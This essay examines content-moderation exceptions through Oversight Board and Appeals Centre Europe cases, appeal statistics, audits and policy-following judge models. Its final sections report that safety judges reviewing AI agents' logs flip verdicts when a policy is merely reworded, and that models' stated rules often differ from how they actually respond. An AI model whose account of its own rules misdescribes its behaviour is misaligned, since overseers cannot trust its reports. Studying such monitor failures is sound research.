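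Seeing more than one image might not have been enough for reviewers to decide correctly. The internal guidance allowed slurs in posts that condemn the slur itself or hateful conduct, but the poem condemned the government and people who stayed at home. Meta told the Board that reviewers may consider intent when it is "clear on the face of the ...", and gave the example of a post that says "I denounce the use of" the slur, which poets rarely write. The Board found that seeing only one image and following the restrictive guidance would each have led reviewers to the wrong decision.

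The Oversight Board recommended that reviewers see every image before deciding. It also recalled a proposal from the "two buttons" case that people should be able to say in their appeal which exception they rely on. The Board's *Metaphorical statement against the president of Peru* (2024) lists this proposal among the recommendations that Meta had carried out or promised to carry out. It is an easy way to give reviewers evidence that the post lacks, although people can also claim satire when their post isn't satirical.

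A mistake about one image can also lead to many wrong removals. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) overturned the removal of a cartoon depicting police violence. Meta had added the cartoon to a bank of images that its systems remove automatically. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won, but Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the Board took up the case.

### When a powerful speaker claims the exception

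On 9 January 2023, Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, streamed a speech to his roughly 14 million Facebook followers. He told opponents who accused his party of stealing votes to choose between the legal system and "a bat", and spoke of sending "gangsters" to their homes. Later in the speech, he said his side did not incite people to use force.

Meta's systems closed the first user reports without human review. Two reviewers then found no violation. Meta's internal experts did find one, but they granted a newsworthiness allowance. They reasoned that most of the hour-and-41-minute speech was about ordinary politics, and that the threats were somewhat equivocal and unconnected to any armed conflict. They also believed that local media had not reported the threats, so the video could warn Cambodians about their government.

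In *Cambodian prime minister* (2023), the Oversight Board accepted that people have an interest in seeing their leader threaten his opponents. But it noted that most Cambodians already knew the regime made such threats, and that one of the outlets Meta cited as reporting them was Cambodian. More importantly, the video was on Hun Sen's own Facebook page, so he was using Facebook to make the threats.

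The Board objected particularly to how Meta had weighed press freedom. Hun Sen's government had shut down almost all independent media. Meta treated the lack of independent media as a reason to keep his video up, reasoning that could let a ruler gain exemptions by shutting down the press.

The Board ordered Meta to remove the video and held that the public interest can never outweigh the harm when a public figure uses the platform to directly incite violence. Other people could still report on such a speech, condemn it or comment on it.

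Meta's *Video of a Speech from the Cambodian Prime Minister* (2023) confirms that the company removed the video. The Board had also recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts for six months, but Meta refused because conditions in Cambodia did not meet its criteria for a crisis. VOA Khmer's *Meta's Decision on Hun Sen Skewered as 'Failure' to Deter Violence* reported the criticism that followed. Meta also said it was considering how to clarify that incitement can't qualify for an allowance. Radio Free Asia's *Meta rejects its oversight board's advice to suspend Hun Sen's Facebook account* quoted an adviser at the International Commission of Jurists, a human rights group, who was watching for that change. Meta's public description of the allowance now includes figures for 2025 but still does not explicitly bar incitement.

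Meta had been stricter in Ethiopia. In November 2021, the communications bureau of the Tigray regional government, which was at war with the federal government, used a Facebook post to urge the federal army to "turn its gun" on the prime minister's "group". The bureau warned that the army would die if it did not surrender. Meta removed the post after two days, and the Oversight Board upheld the removal in *Tigray Communication Affairs Bureau* (2022).

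Meta told the Board that the post was official speech that "could be considered newsworthy". It had not considered an allowance, it said, because allowances don't apply to content that risks contributing to physical harm. About three months after the Board's decision, Meta granted one for Hun Sen's threat to have people beaten. It said the cases differed because there was no armed conflict in Cambodia. That difference may affect how likely the violence was, but it is hard to reconcile with a rule that excludes all content that risks contributing to physical harm.

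The main difference between the posts that won protection and these two is the speaker's relationship to the harm. The Colombian outlet and the person who filmed in Sudan had no power to commit violence, and the harm from their posts was mostly offence, distress or lost privacy. Hun Sen and the Tigrayan authorities had armed forces and were saying whom those forces might hurt. Under the Board's reasoning, a newspaper could have posted the same clip of Hun Sen with a critical caption.

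Posts from official pages can receive exceptions. For example, Meta allowed two that didn't threaten anyone. One was a video from Ukraine's Defence Ministry that briefly showed a charred body, which Meta allowed because the video documented the war. The other was a Brazilian politician's post criticising the government's neglect of cinema, which included a film clip with visible nipples.

In the Cambodian case, the Board said that a leader's position raises both the public interest in a statement and the danger it poses. A system that treated a speaker's prominence only as a reason to allow a statement would therefore get the most dangerous cases wrong.

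### Warning screens and age limits

Platforms can sometimes limit who sees an image instead of removing it or allowing it for everyone. In December 2025, a Czech photographer went to Appeals Centre Europe after Facebook removed an artistic nude in which both nipples were blurred. The Centre overturned the removal and recommended limiting the picture to adults, as Meta's nudity policy provides. Meta restored it in March 2026. The photographer kept an audience and children didn't see the picture, but the dispute took about three months even though the image had complied with the rules from the start.

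The Board considered a warning screen proportionate for the Sudanese video because viewers could still choose to watch it. Some organisations that document abuses told the Board that warning screens may reduce their reach. The Oversight Board (2024) addressed reach in a case about a video of the aftermath of a strike at or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza. Meta's systems had removed the video, and Meta restored it with a warning screen after the Board identified the case. The Board approved of the screen but objected that Meta had also restricted the video's reach. Restricting reach means some people can't choose to watch the video because they are never shown it.

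Removing part of a post is another middle course. In the Argentine case, Meta removed one of the post's eight images and left the others up. But a poem with a missing page can mean something its author didn't intend, especially if readers don't know a page is missing. The Oversight Board suggested telling the author and letting them change or delete the rest of the post.

None of this helps much with a threat. A warning screen can spare viewers a shock, but it would not have protected Hun Sen's opponents from his supporters.

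### Local knowledge

Many of these decisions depended on facts that someone unfamiliar with the country would miss. Meta treated Hun Sen's mention of the courts as non-violent because threatening to sue someone is not a physical threat. The Oversight Board disagreed because his party controlled the courts and people it prosecuted had later suffered violence. He had also spoken of arresting a "traitor" at midnight, which does not suggest due process.

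Both reviewers who cleared the Tigrayan post spoke Amharic, the language it was written in, but that wasn't enough to judge it correctly. The Board, by contrast, can commission research from an institute with more than 3,200 country experts, and takes months to decide a case.

In the Argentine case, the Board wanted Meta to trust reviewers to interpret posts. Meta had objected in an earlier case that guessing at intent invites bias and uneven treatment. The Board was right about the poem, whose meaning was plain to anyone who read all of it. But reviewers with more discretion will wrongly allow some posts and wrongly remove others, and the reviewers in Cambodia and Ethiopia had already been too lenient. It would be safer to give reviewers more context first, such as the full post and a note about current events, and to widen their discretion only if they then decide more accurately.

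### Pressure from police and governments

Platforms sometimes rely on an interested party for local knowledge. In January 2022, London's Metropolitan Police asked Meta to review an Instagram clip of a drill song by the rapper Chinx (OS). Drill is a style of rap whose lyrics often refer to violence. Meta's internal specialists relied on the police's account of a gang conflict, decided that the lyrics contained a veiled threat, and removed the clip.

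In its UK drill music decision, the Board ordered Meta to restore a clip of a drill song. It found too little evidence of a credible threat and thought that Meta had given too little weight to the song as art, since performers in this genre routinely boast about violence. It also objected that Meta had no fair and transparent way of handling police requests, though it did not say that platforms should ignore the police, who may well know about a real danger. The Board heard the case only because Meta referred it. The user could not appeal to the Board, because Meta's internal specialists had made the decision to remove the clip.

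The drill case is unusual because the police request became public. In October 2026, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) issued a statement about Meta's handling of Brazil's elections and of the Instagram account of "No Kings", an American protest movement against President Trump. Combs (2026), in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*, reported that Meta blamed technical glitches while critics complained of suppression. Outsiders may be unable to tell a glitch from a favour to a government. Publishing every official request, with the platform's response, would help them do so, although it would not reveal informal pressure.

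### Is the Board consistent?

Meta defended its refusal to suspend Hun Sen by quoting the Board's own earlier decisions. Those decisions, including the ones on Colombia and Sudan, had said that social media matters more where the state restricts the press. This raises the question of why the same restriction should count against a post in Cambodia.

The best reason for treating Hun Sen differently is that the earlier decisions protected people who were exposing or criticising the state. Press restrictions leave those people with few other outlets, whereas Hun Sen had plenty. The distinction is sound, but the Board needs to reword its factor so that a lack of press freedom favours speakers who suffer from it and gives no advantage to those who caused it.

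Another part of the Cambodian decision is weaker. The Board said that journalists will report a leader's incitement if it is of sufficient public interest. But it had just said that Cambodia had almost no independent journalists and that the remaining outlets were afraid to cover controversial speeches. Foreign media could fill some of the gap, and Meta could preserve removed videos for researchers and reporters, as the Board suggested. Even so, some Cambodians would probably never learn about the threats. The Board could have admitted this and still ordered the removal, because leaving the video up also helped to intimidate people.

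The Board has also restored a Facebook post that quoted a poem calling for killing fascists. The post, which Gizmodo reported on, compared Russian soldiers to Nazis and included a picture of what appeared to be a dead body in Bucha, Ukraine. Restoring it is consistent with the Cambodian ruling, which concerned public figures who directly incite violence. But the Board's broader recommendation after that ruling would make all content that directly incites violence ineligible for an allowance. Someone would then have to decide whether a quoted poem does so, and much of the judgement would shift to the meaning of "directly".

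The Board's decisions on two videos of prisoners of war are harder to reconcile. Meta's rules ban content that reveals a prisoner's identity during a conflict. The Board let Meta keep up a video of captured Armenian soldiers being beaten and mocked, with a warning screen. CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law, records the argument that publicity could pressure the captors to treat their prisoners better. In a Sudanese case, the Board overturned Meta's original decision to leave up a video of armed men from the Rapid Support Forces with a captive in the back of a vehicle, and was concerned that Meta had not removed it quickly enough. That video included support for the group, which Meta lists as dangerous, while the video of the Armenian soldiers accused the captors of abuse. This difference explains the outcomes, but both videos exposed prisoners to similar risks.

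Other complaints about consistency concern Meta rather than the Oversight Board. In a comment on the Tigray case, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out that Meta had made several exceptions to its rules after Russia invaded Ukraine. The Board agreed that Meta's approach to different wars appeared inconsistent, and asked the company to publish its crisis protocol. However, the Board can compare only the cases that reach it, and it chooses difficult ones. It can decide two difficult cases differently under the same principle, but a reader who sees only the outcomes will struggle to tell how the principle separates them.

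## What do appeal statistics show about mistakes?

A ruling can establish that a platform got one post wrong, but not how common the mistake is. Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases it reviewed in the year to March 2026. That figure is not an error rate for all platform decisions, because people who appeal are not a random sample of the people whose posts come down.

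### What Appeals Centre Europe counted

About 12,400 of the disputes that the Centre received that year were eligible. It issued 10,285 decisions:

| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overturned after review | 1,714 | 17% |
| Upheld after review | 1,193 | 12% |
| Default decision for the user | 7,378 | 72% |

Users won 1,714 (59%) of the 2,907 decisions in which a reviewer looked at the material. Including default decisions raises that share to 88%, but the higher figure mostly reflects how often platforms sent nothing.

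Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to resolve a dispute. Its *Transparency Report November 2024 to August 2025* (2025) gave a much lower figure, 19 days, for disputes received in August 2025. However, the data stopped at the end of August, so any August dispute that took longer than a month was still open and apparently wasn't counted.

The headline rate also mixes different kinds of dispute. Some users want their own post or account back, while others want the platform to take down somebody else's post. Appeals Centre Europe overturned 52% of the removals it reviewed, 63% of the decisions to leave a post up, and 35% of the account suspensions. Failures to apply an exception would mostly be among the removals:

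| Rule the platform applied | Removals reviewed | Overturned | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 229 | 111 | 48% |
| Restricted goods and services | 100 | 65 | 65% |
| Hate speech | 77 | 35 | 45% |
| Harassment and bullying | 40 | 17 | 43% |
| Dangerous organisations | 36 | 22 | 61% |
| Fraud and scams | 33 | 19 | 58% |
| Violence and crime | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 18 | 10 | 56% |
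| Violent and graphic content | 14 | 6 | 43% |
| Misinformation | 12 | 0 | 0% |

The restricted goods rule covers medicines and other drugs, so the high rate there fits Meta's trouble with posts about prescriptions. Most of the other rates are based on very few cases. Graphic violence, the category where news footage most needs an exception, had only 14 cases, so one different decision by the Centre would have moved the rate by seven points.

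The Centre doesn't publish how many of these reversals involved an exception. Presumably the 111 nudity reversals include the Czech photographer's picture, which needed no exception. Some of the other 110 must have involved art or health, but the number that did could be 20 or 100.

### Why most decisions are default decisions

Most of the default decisions came from account suspensions. Users have sent Appeals Centre Europe more than 14,000 requests about suspensions since June 2025, and over 5,000 were eligible. The Centre asks the platform for the last post that allegedly broke the rules. By the end of March 2026, it had received this material and ruled in fewer than 150 of these disputes.

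Some platforms said they couldn't find the post, even though the user had supplied the details the platforms had agreed were enough to identify it. Others sent the short biography from the user's profile, which is little use for judging a post. Some argued that Article 21 of the DSA doesn't cover suspensions for repeated violations, a reading the Centre rejects. The share of default decisions was somewhat lower for removed posts, at about two-thirds. YouTube sent its first material only after finalising a data-sharing agreement with the Centre, some time after October 2025.

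A default decision is not evidence of a mistake, because nobody has judged the post. The Centre hears every week from users who are frustrated with the process.

The missing material also makes the 59% harder to interpret. Platforms may find recent posts easier to retrieve, or may be more willing to send posts when they are confident in their decision. Either would make the reviewed disputes differ from the rest, and outsiders can't tell in which direction.

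### Figures from other bodies

*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* compares five of the nine certified EU bodies, the ones that had published reports. Eder, Russo and colleagues, who wrote it, work for User Rights, a certified body in Berlin, and Tremau, a company that sells moderation software and advice, so they have an interest in showing that the system is useful.

User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of its concluded proceedings, but in only 72.1% of those where it carried out a substantive legal review. Missing material probably explains much of the difference. Among cases where the platform should have supplied the restricted post, User Rights had to decide 66% without the necessary information, and it decided nearly all of those in the user's favor. RTR, which runs Austria's dispute settlement body, reported that a complicated onboarding process for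 platforms had hindered cooperation in about 44% of the body's admissible cases.

Procedure also affects the numbers. User Rights first shows the user's complaint to the platform and lets it reverse its decision, and 35.8% of completed cases ended this way. At another body, CEAH, 16 of 165 cases did. If platforms use this step to correct their most obvious mistakes, the remaining cases will be harder to decide. A body with this step could then overturn fewer decisions than one without it, even if the platforms made mistakes equally often.

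Winning an appeal doesn't guarantee that the platform will act on the decision. Eder and colleagues report that content ended up as User Rights had recommended in nearly 90% of cases at TikTok and around 13% at Meta's platforms. Appeals Centre Europe sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from three groups that campaign against hate speech, and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out.

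Platforms handle far more appeals internally than out-of-court bodies do. The European Commission reports that users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions internally since the Digital Services Act began to apply, and that platforms reversed 30% of them. In the first half of 2025, out-of-court bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the closed cases.

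The Oversight Board's numbers are even less suited to measuring mistakes. According to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025), the Board received 558,235 appeals in 2024 and issued 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600 appeals. Of the 65 decisions, 31 were summary decisions, in which Meta had already admitted the error. An overturn rate calculated from the 65 would mainly reflect how the Board picks its cases.

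Meta also publishes an estimate that doesn't depend on appeals, called precision, which is the share of its removals that were correct. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put precision at around 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram at the end of June 2026, which implies that 8 or 9% of removals were wrong.

| Source | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals Centre Europe | 59% | Disputes in which a reviewer saw the material and disagreed with the platform |
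| Appeals Centre Europe | 88% | All decisions in the user's favour, including defaults |
| User Rights, in Eder and colleagues | 84.4% | Concluded proceedings in which the platform's decision was unjustified |
| User Rights, in Eder and colleagues | 72.1% | The same, for cases with a substantive legal review |
| European Commission | 30% | Internal appeals in which the platform reversed itself |
| European Commission | 52% | Closed out-of-court cases about three platforms, first half of 2025 |
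| Meta | 8–9% | Estimated share of removals that were wrong, whether or not anyone appealed |

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

A platform can have a low error rate and still have a high overturn rate. Suppose it removes 10,000 posts and 500 of those removals are wrong, an error rate of 5%. People whose posts were wrongly removed are more likely to appeal, so say 20% of them do, compared with 1% of the people whose posts broke the rules.

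The reviewer then gets 100 appeals against wrong removals and 95 against right ones (1% of 9,500). If the reviewer decides every appeal correctly, the overturn rate is 100 out of 195, or about 51%. The other 400 people with a good case never appealed.

The general relationship is simplest in terms of odds:

odds of an overturn = odds of an error × (appeal rate of wrongly affected users ÷ appeal rate of rightly affected users)

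In the example this is 5/95 × 20, or 100/95. The overturn rate equals the error rate only if both groups are equally likely to appeal. Otherwise, calculating one from the other requires the ratio of the two groups' appeal rates, which appeal statistics don't include. The table changes one number at a time.

| Change to the example | Error rate | Successful appeals | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
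| None | 5% | 100 of 195 | 51% |
| 4% of rightly affected users appeal | 5% | 100 of 480 | 21% |
| 2% of wrongly affected users appeal | 5% | 10 of 105 | 10% |
| 1,000 removals are wrong | 10% | 200 of 290 | 69% |

In the second row, the platform makes the same number of mistakes as before. It might just have replaced a long appeal form with a button, so more people with hopeless cases appeal. This may partly explain why platforms' internal appeals succeed less often than out-of-court disputes, which take more effort to file. Another possible reason is that platforms are judging their own decisions.

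The third row is more worrying. If wrongly affected users give up because the process is slow or isn't in their language, the overturn rate falls and the platform looks better.

Meta's precision figures don't necessarily conflict with those of Appeals Centre Europe, which overturned 55% of the Facebook removals and 47% of the Instagram removals it reviewed. Both sets of figures could be right if users affected by wrongful removals were about 12 times as likely as others to get a reviewed decision for Facebook, and about 10 times as likely for Instagram. The appeal statistics can't confirm those ratios, and Meta's figures are global and cover a different period.

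### Casework as data for an AI system

Reviewed cases could be useful for training or testing a classifier or a judge model because each comes with a considered verdict. Default decisions would have to be removed first. They make up 81% of the outcomes in users' favour at Appeals Centre Europe, and a model trained on them would learn which posts platforms fail to send to the Centre.

The remaining collection is small and lopsided. Facebook and Instagram account for more than four-fifths of the Centre's eligible disputes. Almost half of its reviewed decisions concern posts reported as hate speech that the platform left up. Over a third came from three organisations that look for such posts in order to document them. In March 2026 another group, Vigilia Tech, submitted hundreds of disputes about racist Instagram posts connected with a Liverpool–Galatasaray football match. The Centre had reviewed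 20 of them and overturned Meta every time. These complaints are legitimate, but training a model on them would expose it to far more football abuse than a typical moderator sees.

Campaigns like these can also shift overturn rates. The earlier report from Appeals Centre Europe gave a rate of 50% for hate speech, while the later figures come to about 69% for removals and posts left up combined. The bulk submissions could easily explain this change on their own, though platforms may have become worse at recognising hate speech.

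The Oversight Board's appeals are also spread unevenly across regions. In 2024, 33% came from the United States and Canada, 7% from Central and South Asia and 3% from sub-Saharan Africa. The Board then chose cases for their importance, so a routine mistake in a language with few appeals is unlikely to appear in the data.

Appeal statistics can also include the same mistake many times. The Colombian police cartoon led to about 210 successful appeals, so training a model on all of them would repeat the same picture about 210 times.

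Other verdicts were right when they were made but are wrong now. Meta used to remove posts that called people on its list of dangerous individuals "shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr". According to the Oversight Board, this word once led to more removals than any other. Meta effectively ended the blanket ban after the Board objected, so an old removal that correctly applied the ban would now teach a model the wrong rule. Rules can also become stricter or narrower. Meta announced in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it would remove content about QAnon and Antifa when it appears with signals of a threat. Each case in a dataset therefore needs a date and the text of the rule that applied, and someone has to recheck it when the rule changes.

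Still, casework is good at revealing recurring failures. The repeated removal of breast cancer posts is a problem however often it happens, and a developer can test whether a new system makes the same mistake. One case can also draw attention to many similar posts. After a 2022 decision about a video of a sexual assault in India, Meta created an exception for certain posts that raise awareness of such abuse. The Oversight Board reports that more than 15,000 posts met the new criteria in three months, including some that Meta would previously have removed.

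Appeal decisions are also a good source of hard test cases, because a small change in the facts of a disputed post would often change the answer. User Rights publishes anonymised decisions, which Eder and colleagues recommend for their reasoning, and a tester could use them alongside the Board's. But a score on such a test is not an estimate of accuracy in ordinary use. A model that gets 70% of the Board's cases right might do much better on everyday posts, most of which are easy.

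For the reasons above, appeal statistics can't be used to estimate how often mistakes happen or to set thresholds. Suppose an engineer wants a person to check any removal that has more than a 20% chance of being wrong, and estimates that chance from appealed cases. In the invented example, about half of the appealed removals were wrong, so a typical removal would seem to need checking, but only 5% of all removals were wrong. The engineer could correct for this by dividing the odds of a mistake by 20, but would have to know how often people appeal wrong removals and how often they appeal correct ones. Even then, the ratio of those two rates would probably differ between a cancer charity and a teenager with a meme.

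### Random audits

A platform can estimate its error rate by having people re-judge a random sample of its decisions, including those that nobody appealed. If the true error rate is 5%, a random sample of 1,000 removals will usually give an estimate within about 1.4 percentage points of it. Reviewing 1,000 posts is a modest amount of work for a company that removes millions.

The Oversight Board recommended such an audit in January 2021, in the Brazilian breast cancer case. Meta's *Case on breast cancer symptoms and nudity* (2023) reports that the company needed more time to answer the related request for reversal figures because many decisions mix human and automated work. The Board also asked for error rates by country and language under each rule. In the third quarter of 2023, Meta was still working on how to define its accuracy measures.

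Meta published its first precision figures in December 2025, almost five years after the Board's request. In *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), it reported precision of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, and acknowledged that about one removal in ten was a mistake. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes the method. Staff sample content that Meta has acted on, in several languages, and label each item as violating or not. Two people may label the same item, and a third breaks ties. Meta then calculates a 95% range for the result.

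This measurement is much more informative than an overturn rate, but a global average is nearly useless for judging exceptions. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) reports that the company acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam on Facebook each quarter, but on fewer than 10 million under its rule on violence and incitement. If 300 million spam removals were 95% correct and 5 million violence removals were only 60% correct, overall precision would still be above 94%. Meta avoids this problem internally by measuring precision separately for different rules, so it could presumably publish more of those figures.

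Even with a figure for the nudity rule, we would know little about what happens to medical posts. Meta told the Board that Instagram has very few breast cancer posts compared with posts that break the nudity rule, so its classifier had few examples to learn from. (Meta also disputed the Board's account of the error, saying that its system had not failed to recognise the words "breast cancer".) If one nudity removal in 500 is a health post, a random sample of 1,000 removals will contain about two. Auditors would need to draw extra samples of posts from health accounts or with medical words, then weight the results by how common those posts are. They should also keep the ordinary random sample, since a search for medical words could miss posts like the ovulation video.

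For someone running a cancer charity, the more important number is the chance that a permitted post will be removed. Suppose users share 1,000 permitted cancer posts in a month, and the platform removes 200 of them among a million nudity removals. Those mistakes lower the precision of the nudity rule by only 0.02 percentage points, even though the platform removed one in five permitted cancer posts. To measure this, auditors have to sample posts that stayed up as well as those that were removed. The same sample would show how often the platform leaves up violations presented as health information.

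An audit also depends on accurate labels. In late 2025, the measured share of Instagram views that went to nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent rise to better reviewer training and changed workflows, which altered how reviewers labelled the samples. If a change in training can affect a measurement that much, auditors who misunderstand an exception in the same way as the original reviewers will confirm their mistakes. Two human reviewers agreed that the Adderall post broke the rules, and a third with the same instructions might well have agreed. Auditors should therefore see the whole post and its context without knowing the original decision, and outside experts should check some of their labels.

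Meta also disclosed that a bug had more than doubled its wrongful removals for a very short time in late 2025. A continuous audit can catch a fault like this within days, whereas Appeals Centre Europe takes an average of two months to decide a dispute.

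## Can a model apply an exception written in policy text?

Meta kept removing breast cancer posts under a rule that already had an exception for them. Meta said this was partly because its classifier had few such posts to learn from. A judge model might avoid this problem because someone can give it the exception in words.

Researchers call this approach policy-as-prompt moderation. CoPE, a small judge model from the company Zentropi, works this way. In *CoPE* (2025), Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues write every policy in four parts:

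- a definition of the subject, such as hate speech or sexual content;
- a list of what the policy forbids;
- a list of exceptions;
- examples of borderline cases.

CoPE reads the policy and a piece of text, then outputs a single digit, 0 or 1, as its verdict. It gives no reasons.

### Writing out the breast cancer exception

In this format, a nudity rule with an exception for breast cancer might look like the following. The wording is invented and much shorter than Meta's. CoPE handles only text, so a judge for this policy would also have to process images.

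> Nudity means a photograph that shows an uncovered female nipple. A post may not contain nudity unless an exception applies. Nudity is allowed if the post's caption, or the words inside the image, describe breast cancer symptoms, self-examination, treatment or recovery. A photograph of a mastectomy scar or a reconstructed nipple is allowed without such words. Neither exception covers a post that offers sexual services or links to them. Among borderline cases, photographs of symptoms under a Portuguese title about breast cancer are allowed without a caption, but the same photographs with no words at all are forbidden. A photograph of a nipple tattoo after a mastectomy, with the caption "Finally done", is allowed. A topless portrait with the caption "Pink October" and a link to a sex chat line is forbidden.

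Under this policy, the decision depends on what a reviewer can see (words, scars and links), not on whether the user wanted to raise awareness.

All of CoPE's policies likewise leave out criteria that depend on what a post's author intended or on whether a claim is true. Chakrabarti and colleagues excluded these criteria because a judge would need outside information or a subjective interpretation to apply them. They wanted each policy to give one right answer for every post, which different readers would reach independently. Vague policies also cause a problem in training, because a model can often get the answer right by guessing what people generally find offensive, without having to learn to read the policy.

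The drawback is that evidence of a purpose can be missing or faked. A patient's photograph of a symptom would be removed if it had no text, and someone could keep a topless portrait up by adding a few insincere lines about self-examination. For breast cancer, these errors seem acceptable. The 15 posts in the Oversight Board's 2025 decision would probably all pass, since they consisted of drawings, scars and tattoos, and photographs with personal stories.

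It would work much less well for the Argentine protest poem, because nobody can list in advance the words that show a poem isn't endorsing a slur.

Some policies for judge models have looser exceptions. *ADAGUARD* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge model built at the bank Capital One. One of the paper's sample policies forbids coded language that demeans people for characteristics such as race, but permits academic and journalistic discussion of such language, "provided the framing is clearly analytical rather than endorsing". This exception would protect more legitimate posts than a list of words would, but the judge model has to decide what counts as analytical, and reasonable readers will sometimes disagree about that.

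### Training a model to follow the text

A language model may classify posts using the rough concept of hate speech it already has instead of the policy it is given. CoPE's training discourages this by presenting the same post under several policies that require different verdicts, so a model that doesn't use the policy will get some of them wrong. For example, a mildly insulting post about a religious group breaks a policy against all demeaning remarks but complies with one that forbids only threats of violence.

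To build the training data, the team wrote a moderately strict policy for each of seven subjects and then four stricter or looser versions of it. They varied the strictness partly by adding, widening or removing exceptions, so CoPE's training data included these changes directly. For some subjects they also changed small details, such as taking one group off the list of protected groups, which produced about 15 to 25 policies for each of those subjects.

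The team also needed correct labels, so they had a language model reword each policy and an automated moderation tool label the posts under both versions. People then reviewed the posts whose two labels differed and clarified the policy where its wording was unclear. They repeated this until the two sets of labels nearly matched. The method is good at finding unclear wording, but it can miss mistakes that the tool makes under both versions.

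The table shows CoPE's results on posts and policy versions held out from its training. Recall is the share of violations that the model flagged, and F1 combines precision and recall.

| Subject | CoPE precision | CoPE recall | CoPE F1 | GPT-4o F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 89% | 93% | 91% | 87% |
| Toxic speech | 93% | 87% | 90% | 75% |
| Sexual content | 96% | 83% | 89% | 82% |
| Self-harm | 83% | 93% | 88% | 88% |
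| Harassment | 69% | 78% | 73% | 30% |

GPT-4o is an old model by now, so beating it is weak evidence of how CoPE would compare with current ones. The more useful result is that a model small enough to run on a single consumer-grade graphics card can follow policies it wasn't trained on. On an outside set of hate speech examples, CoPE and GPT-4o both scored 84%. All the tests were in English.

These figures don't show how well CoPE applies exceptions. If only a few test posts fell under an exception, the model could get all of them wrong and still score well, just as a platform can wrongly remove many cancer posts without much effect on its average precision.

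AdaGuard's training addresses exceptions more directly. The model can write out its reasoning before it gives a verdict, and during training a larger model marks this reasoning on eight points. One of them is "Exception and Nuance Recognition", with a scale that includes these marks:

- 1 if the reasoning ignores an exception that matters to the case;
- 3 if it identifies the exception but doesn't check whether it applies;
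- 5 if it identifies every relevant exception and checks each one.

A policy without exceptions gets a 5 automatically. The overall reasoning mark can raise or lower the reward for a correct verdict by up to half. A model that allows a cancer post because it overlooked the nipple should therefore get a smaller reward than one that noticed the nipple and applied the exception.

Kazemi Rad and colleagues report no separate test result for exceptions. Overall, AdaGuard reached an F1 of 88.2% on policies about subjects they had kept out of its training, while a general-purpose model several times its size got 88.8%. When they scored each policy separately, AdaGuard got 90% on easy combinations of input and policy but only 63.5% on hard ones. They counted a combination as hard if at least one of three models often changed its verdict when asked repeatedly. Exceptions probably make a combination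 more likely to be hard.

Written reasoning didn't always help either. Late in training, it corrected a wrong verdict in about 23% of the cases where the model used it, and turned a right verdict into a wrong one in about 17%. Language models wrote the test policies and supplied the reference verdicts. If those models misread an exception the same way AdaGuard does, the test would count the mistake as correct.

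### Does the verdict depend on the wording?

If a judge model understands an exception, its rulings shouldn't depend on where in the policy the exception appears. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested this with judges that read logs of AI agents' actions and ruled the behaviour safe or unsafe under a written policy. The logs are quite different from social media posts, but the judges' task is similar.

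The researchers reworded the policy in three ways that kept its meaning. They restructured sentences, replaced words with equivalents (such as "is prohibited from" for "must not"), and moved exceptions from the middle of the text into a section at the front. Three people had to agree that each rewrite preserved the exceptions, the strength of the obligations and four other features.

Models sometimes change their answers even when nothing in the input has changed, so the researchers also ran each original prompt three times. They then calculated:

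excess flip rate = share of verdicts that change after a rewrite − share that change when the same prompt is run again

The first column of figures below is the share that changed on a rerun. The others are excess flip rates.

| Judge | Same prompt again | Sentences restructured | Words replaced | Exceptions moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% |
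| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% |

The first four are small, cheap models of the kind companies use for high-volume checking. Moving the exceptions affected three of them more than the other rewrites did, while the fourth, Gemini 3 Flash, was most sensitive to sentence structure. GPT-5.6-sol, a much more capable model, showed no excess flips.

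The policy did affect the judges' verdicts. When the researchers replaced a strict version with a lenient one, between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge. All but one of the 516 changes went from unsafe to safe, as they should. Weng and colleagues conclude that judges respond with comparable strength to real and meaningless changes. This seems exaggerated, because the smallest real effect was about three times the largest meaningless one. Still, moving a paragraph changed an extra 9% of verdicts, which is a lot for an edit that doesn't alter the policy's meaning.

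In one case, an AI agent had refused a clearly illegal request. The judge called the refusal unsafe every time under the original policy order, but safe when an unrelated exception was moved to the front. The second verdict looks correct. So a flip is a sign that a judge is unreliable, but it doesn't show which verdict to trust.

GPT-5.6-sol's result suggests that more capable models can cope with rewording. But it still gave different verdicts on the same prompt in 6.3% of the pairs of runs, which matters if several users report the same post and each report triggers a new check. The test policy was also far simpler than Meta's nudity standard, and the researchers haven't tested anything of that size. With a second policy, GPT-5.4-mini went from having the lowest excess flip rate of the small judges to having the highest, so an operator would need to repeat the test on its own rules.

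*Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) suggests that an operator would be unwise to skip the written policy and rely on the rules a model picked up in training. Mittal asked four models to state their rules for 45 kinds of sensitive request, including any exceptions, and compared those rules with how the models responded to test requests. The average match ranged from about 25% for Llama-3.3-70B to 80% for o4-mini. For rules that set specific conditions for helping, it ranged from 12% to 78%.

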